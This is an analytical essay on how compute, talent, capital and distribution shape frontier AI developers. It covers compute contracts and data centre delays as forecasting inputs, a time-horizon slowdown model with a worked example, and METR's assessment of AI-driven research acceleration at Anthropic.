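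Experienced researchers are scarce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development. A company can hire some of them by paying very high salaries, but it can't quickly recreate a team that has trained several large models together. Meta's later talks about supplying capacity to Anthropic suggest that some of its chips may be worth more to another developer than to Meta.

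SpaceX, which now develops Grok, provides a clearer example of chips moving to another developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. SpaceX later rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, as the pooling example predicts when one company has plenty of chips and another can make better use of them. However, SpaceX also had technical reasons to rent it out, since it had reportedly struggled to connect that data centre to its others.

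Amazon has its own Nova models, but in 2026 it also agreed to invest heavily in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it evidently didn't expect its own models to replace theirs soon. Amazon may have less need to lead, because it earns money when customers use Claude through its cloud. A large research effort would also use some of its best chips to compete with its best customers. Amazon's investment in other labs therefore doesn't prove that it tried as hard as Anthropic and failed for lack of talent.

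#### Strong research with fewer chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, are the most serious challenge to the claim. American export rules limit the chips they can buy, and Chinese developers generally have much less compute than their American competitors. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. (The figure for o1 is a rough guess.)

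Under the production function, a developer with equally good researchers and a tenth of the leader's compute would produce 32% of the leader's research output at an elasticity of 1, or 18% at 0.5. Lower salaries could help a little. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If DeepSeek used the savings to hire twice as many researchers, its output would rise by 41% at an elasticity of 1 but only 5% at 0.5.

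Chinese developers have not fallen further behind every year, although on those numbers they would if they had to discover everything themselves. Epoch AI found that models with publicly available weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. The gap had widened only slightly since the previous October.

Part of the explanation is that a follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's research. It can learn from papers, hire people from other companies, or work out how to reproduce a result once it knows the result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But a follower still has to work out the details and train a new model, and meanwhile the leader keeps improving its own.

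Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps more. Epoch AI thinks it could let a developer approach frontier performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while researchers can distil R1's reasoning into another model with about four billion.

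Distillation has limits, however. After distillation from R1, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%. Leading developers can also keep their best models private.

A stable four-month gap is therefore good evidence that a strong team can follow the leaders with much less compute, but weaker evidence that such a team could replace them. DeepSeek found efficient methods out of necessity, but developers with more chips can adopt them too. 凤凰网 reports that Microsoft says MAI-Base-2 needs only a twelfth as much computation as a comparable DeepSeek model, so developers with plenty of compute can also be very efficient.

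#### Google

Google had all four resources long before its competitors. Its researchers invented the Transformer, it designed its own chips, and its products reached billions of people. Yet OpenAI, with Microsoft's computing and very little distribution of its own, released ChatGPT in 2022, before Google released a comparable chatbot. A company can have everything it needs and still hesitate or choose the wrong project, particularly if it has an existing business to protect.

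Google benefited more from its size once it concentrated on Gemini. Its position in 2026 supports the view that combined resources help a company stay at the frontier, but its slow start shows that they don't guarantee the lead.

### Exceptions and selection bias

Not every developer needs all four resources from the beginning. OpenAI and Anthropic built impressive models before they had many customers, because money from investors and partners could replace revenue. Many useful methods also came from small experiments. Talent and some compute seem necessary at every stage, but distribution becomes important mainly when a developer has to pay for much larger training runs.

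The amount of each resource can also vary a lot. GPT-5, R1 and MAI-Base-2 all did well with less training compute than some competing models. But their developers all had more than minimal compute, and OpenAI and Microsoft had some of the world's largest computing fleets for experiments.

Selection bias makes comparisons between companies less convincing. Suppose 100 start-ups have equal resources and five succeed by luck. Investors then give those five money, cloud companies offer them chips, and researchers ask to join them. A few years later, all five leading developers have all these added resources and none of the other 95 does, even though the added resources did not cause the original success.

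At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the resources came before most of the success, which is weak evidence that they contributed to it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, before OpenAI had a successful product, and Anthropic bought large amounts of compute when it had almost no revenue. But the investors had chosen teams that already looked promising, and they might have picked the likely winners without doing much to help them.

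The labels in the comparison also depend on hindsight. If Inflection had become a leading developer, people might now describe its $1.3 billion as plenty of capital. If Meta's next model takes the lead, its old problem may look like poor management instead of a shortage of talent. The comparison also leaves out companies that never raised enough money to release a model, which probably makes compute look less important than it is.

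Changes that a company didn't choose provide better evidence. American export rules restricted DeepSeek's access to chips regardless of how good its researchers were, so the company's own success or failure can't explain the restriction. DeepSeek stayed competitive but had to design its models around slower hardware, and Chinese developers as a group remained behind American ones. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, suggested that the gap may be widening. The effect of compute is still hard to isolate, because these Chinese developers could learn from American models built with far more chips.

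## What partnerships imply for forecasts of AI progress

OpenAI and Anthropic sign contracts for compute years before they use it, so forecasters can use the contracts to estimate how capable future models will be. Forecasters first have to estimate how much of the promised capacity will be running by a given date, how much of it will go to research, and how researchers will divide it between training runs and experiments. They use these estimates to calculate the growth in effective compute, then convert that growth into a measure of what models can do.

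One common measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. If a model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because models fail more often at longer tasks. The 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

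### Why announced capacity isn't usable capacity

Announcements usually give a data centre's finished size, but large sites open in stages. Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be fully running 18 months later. Anthropic leases TPU systems that lenders are paying for in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

Many projects are also late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centre projects due to open that year, needing 16 GW of power in total, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. According to Latitude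 Media, the developer QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction after missing an end-of-2025 deadline. Most other developers don't publish enough for outsiders to check their progress.

Some of these delays affect OpenAI directly. In December 2025 Oracle postponed several of OpenAI's sites from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, and the Stargate partners later halted planned sites in the UK and Norway. MEED also cites a database of 583 projects announced in 2025, of which 90% hadn't reached construction. Many of those will still go ahead, since large projects take a long time to plan, but a forecaster shouldn't count them as capacity for 2027.

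Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of those were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. Finally, a developer, a cloud company and a landlord may each announce the same capacity, so adding up their announcements can count it three times.

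### How a compute slowdown would affect progress

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out how compute affects time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, dA/dt is how fast methods improve. The exponent λ sets how much extra experimental compute helps, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better.

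If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the extra experiments eventually just offset the rising difficulty, and A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute also stay in the same proportion, then:

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here s is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates up to 2025, which implies that s was constant too. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

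To check whether s is constant, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within groups, or 95% after a correction for how each model divided its compute between size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The support for a constant s is modest, because the comparison covers only two families and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

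They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. It reaches an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

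If the shrinking gains among the largest models reflect a real pattern, AI would become able to do week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two. The dates are already less useful than the formula because OpenAI has signed large deals with AMD, Amazon and others since it made those forecasts.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 2 GW running at the end of 2026 and contracts for another 6 GW by the end of 2027, but only 4 GW arrives on time. Its existing capacity provides the equivalent of 0.9 million H100s per gigawatt, about the same as OpenAI's at the end of 2025. The new capacity uses newer chips and provides 1.35 million per gigawatt. Half of the compute goes to research, and a tenth of a year's research compute goes into the final training run. The developer's best model has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours.

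The example uses the paper's values of 0.454 for s and 0.95 for λ/β. The last column shows what happens if all the new capacity arrives a year late.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027, 4 GW on time | End of 2027, new capacity a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running capacity | 2 GW | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| H100 equivalents | 1.8 million | 7.2 million | 1.8 million |
| H100 equivalents for research | 0.9 million | 3.6 million | 0.9 million |
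| Final training run (operations) | 0.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3.7 | 1 to 3.7 |
| Effective compute, relative to 2026 | 1 | 14.9 | 1 to 3.7 |
| Time horizon | 20 hours | 68 hours | 20 to 36 hours |

With four times the compute, methods become 4^0.95, or about 3.7, times as efficient. Effective compute rises 14.9-fold, and the time horizon rises by a factor of 14.9^0.454, or about 3.4. This estimate applies to the models the developer could build with that capacity, which it would release some months later. A forecaster who assumed that all 6 GW would arrive on time would have predicted a time horizon of 90 hours.

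The range in the last column depends on how much researchers can improve methods without new chips. At the bottom of the range, methods stop improving when compute stops growing. This is too pessimistic for a single year, because the formula describes long-run growth and researchers would still find some improvements with the chips they have. At the top, methods improve as fast as they would have with the new chips. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the delay sets the developer back six months to a year.

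The developer could reduce the effect of the delay by moving chips from serving customers to research. If it raised the research share from half to three quarters, the lower figure would rise from 20 hours to about 29. But it would lose revenue just before payments for the late capacity began.

### Whether labour can make up for missing compute

The slowdown paper assumes that only experimental compute limits research, which rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more chips. Results from studies of how well labour can replace compute differ too much to settle whether this assumption is right.

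In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add human researchers to the model, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. They give labour about two thirds of the weight in research, although Ho and Whitfill, whose estimate they cite, attribute about two thirds to compute. Swapping the weights would bring the result closer to 50%.

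The weights matter much more if AI does the research, because labour could then grow far faster than any company can hire researchers. The table applies the appendix's formula to a case where effective labour grows tenfold a year.

| Annual growth in compute and labour | Growth of time horizon, labour weighted 2/3 | Growth of time horizon, labour weighted 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4-fold, labour 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
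| Compute 2-fold, labour 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Compute 2-fold, labour 10-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.3-fold |

AI researchers would more than make up for the compute slowdown with the higher weight on labour, but for less than half of it with the lower weight. In both cases labour would have to grow tenfold every year, and this formula puts no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. The gains would be smaller if labour and compute are strong complements.

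### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

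The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue this, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

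METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check these claims properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

If METR is right, a forecaster who looked only at the growth of training compute would have missed the acceleration. But this doesn't show that Anthropic needed less compute overall, because METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover the compute used for experiments or for the inference that AI researchers use.

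Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to boost labour to double the overall pace of progress if experimental compute hadn't grown any faster. Capabilities depend on both methods and training compute, so doubling the pace through methods alone means improving them perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or 4-fold to 9-fold. It also has to keep growing as improvements get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that a gain of about 10-fold is needed today. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that a 3.5-fold gain for researchers would be enough to double overall research and development.

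The required gain is much smaller if research compute grew faster too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its researchers faster. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs are 2.5 times as large, progress is 2.5 times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

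Anthropic's spending fits this argument. According to Epoch AI, its compute bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's bill grew about 2.4-fold between those years, so Anthropic's must have grown at a similar rate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bill was nearly four times as large as a year earlier, and most of it was for research. Compute rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026, but even if all of Anthropic's prices rose that much, it would still have used about three times as much compute as a year earlier.

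METR's assessment is therefore evidence of a weaker link between progress and training compute, but progress probably depends on total research compute as much as ever. AI systems that do research may even strengthen that dependence, because they run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments and come up with more ideas to test. If a partner delivers compute late, a developer that relies on these systems loses some of its labour as well as some of its experiments.

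Forecasts that give AI a larger role in research still differ widely. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published two months before METR's assessment, estimated that AI's contribution was still too weak to sustain such an acceleration on its own.

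The one-year extrapolation depends on AI's contribution continuing to grow quickly, but METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this could change soon. Even if the slowdown paper is right to warn about compute, its forecast of 2033 seems too late if AI labour keeps growing even roughly as fast as Cotra estimates.

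### Limits that partners can't remove quickly

Power, chips and local permission are harder to get quickly than money, so financing is probably not the most immediate limit on frontier compute. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to hold it back in the near term, because investors had lent nearly $50 billion for an Anthropic building programme that the company announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion.

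Sightline blamed delays on a lack of power, shortages of grid equipment and opposition from local communities. A developer can get around some of this by working with several builders that already have power connections and permits. Anthropic is doing this at five sites with a combined 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. But this mostly changes who gets the available connections, and adding new ones takes much longer. Opposition is a bigger threat to sites that don't have permits yet, so it probably puts capacity planned for 2028 and later at more risk than capacity planned for 2027.

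The size of the largest site matters too, because a big training run needs closely connected chips. That size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects that no site will be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects a return to trend around the start of 2028, when two very large sites are due to be finished. Until then, a developer that wants a much larger run will probably have to spread it over several sites, which is technically difficult.

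Memory is another constraint. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory for fast access to data, and Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers make it and that a few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips. A wealthy partner can reserve more of this supply for its developer, but competitors then get less until someone builds new factories, which takes years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

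The slowdown formula implies that if their compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, time horizons would double about every nine months instead of every seven. But threefold growth may not last either. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that from that level, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year. It thinks that could happen only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Even without that speedup, progress would continue, because flat spending would still add more and better chips for years.

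### Indicators to track

Delivered power is the most useful early sign of how much compute developers will have, and a much better one than a signed contract. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in late November 2026, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when builders clear the land at large American sites and when electricity first flows.

The share of compute that goes to research matters just as much. In the worked example, raising it from half to three quarters gives researchers as much additional compute as a 50% increase in capacity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI, and gives Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, which outsiders currently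 have little means of checking. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and working on safety.

It would also help to know how fast methods improve inside each company. Published estimates of this rate differ so much that it is a far larger uncertainty than whether a data centre opens on time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish the rate, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference.

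Capability scores need more careful interpretation than they used to. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. If scores level off in 2027, the cause could be late chips or tests that have become too easy.

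Contract cancellations are easy to misread because their effect on research depends on the cause. If Anthropic ended its agreements with SpaceX because its new TPUs had arrived, its research would hardly suffer, but if SpaceX took the chips back for Grok, Anthropic might have to delay experiments. Chip rental prices can help identify the cause. If prices are falling when developers cancel contracts, demand is probably weakening, but if prices are rising, the capacity is probably late or has gone to someone else.
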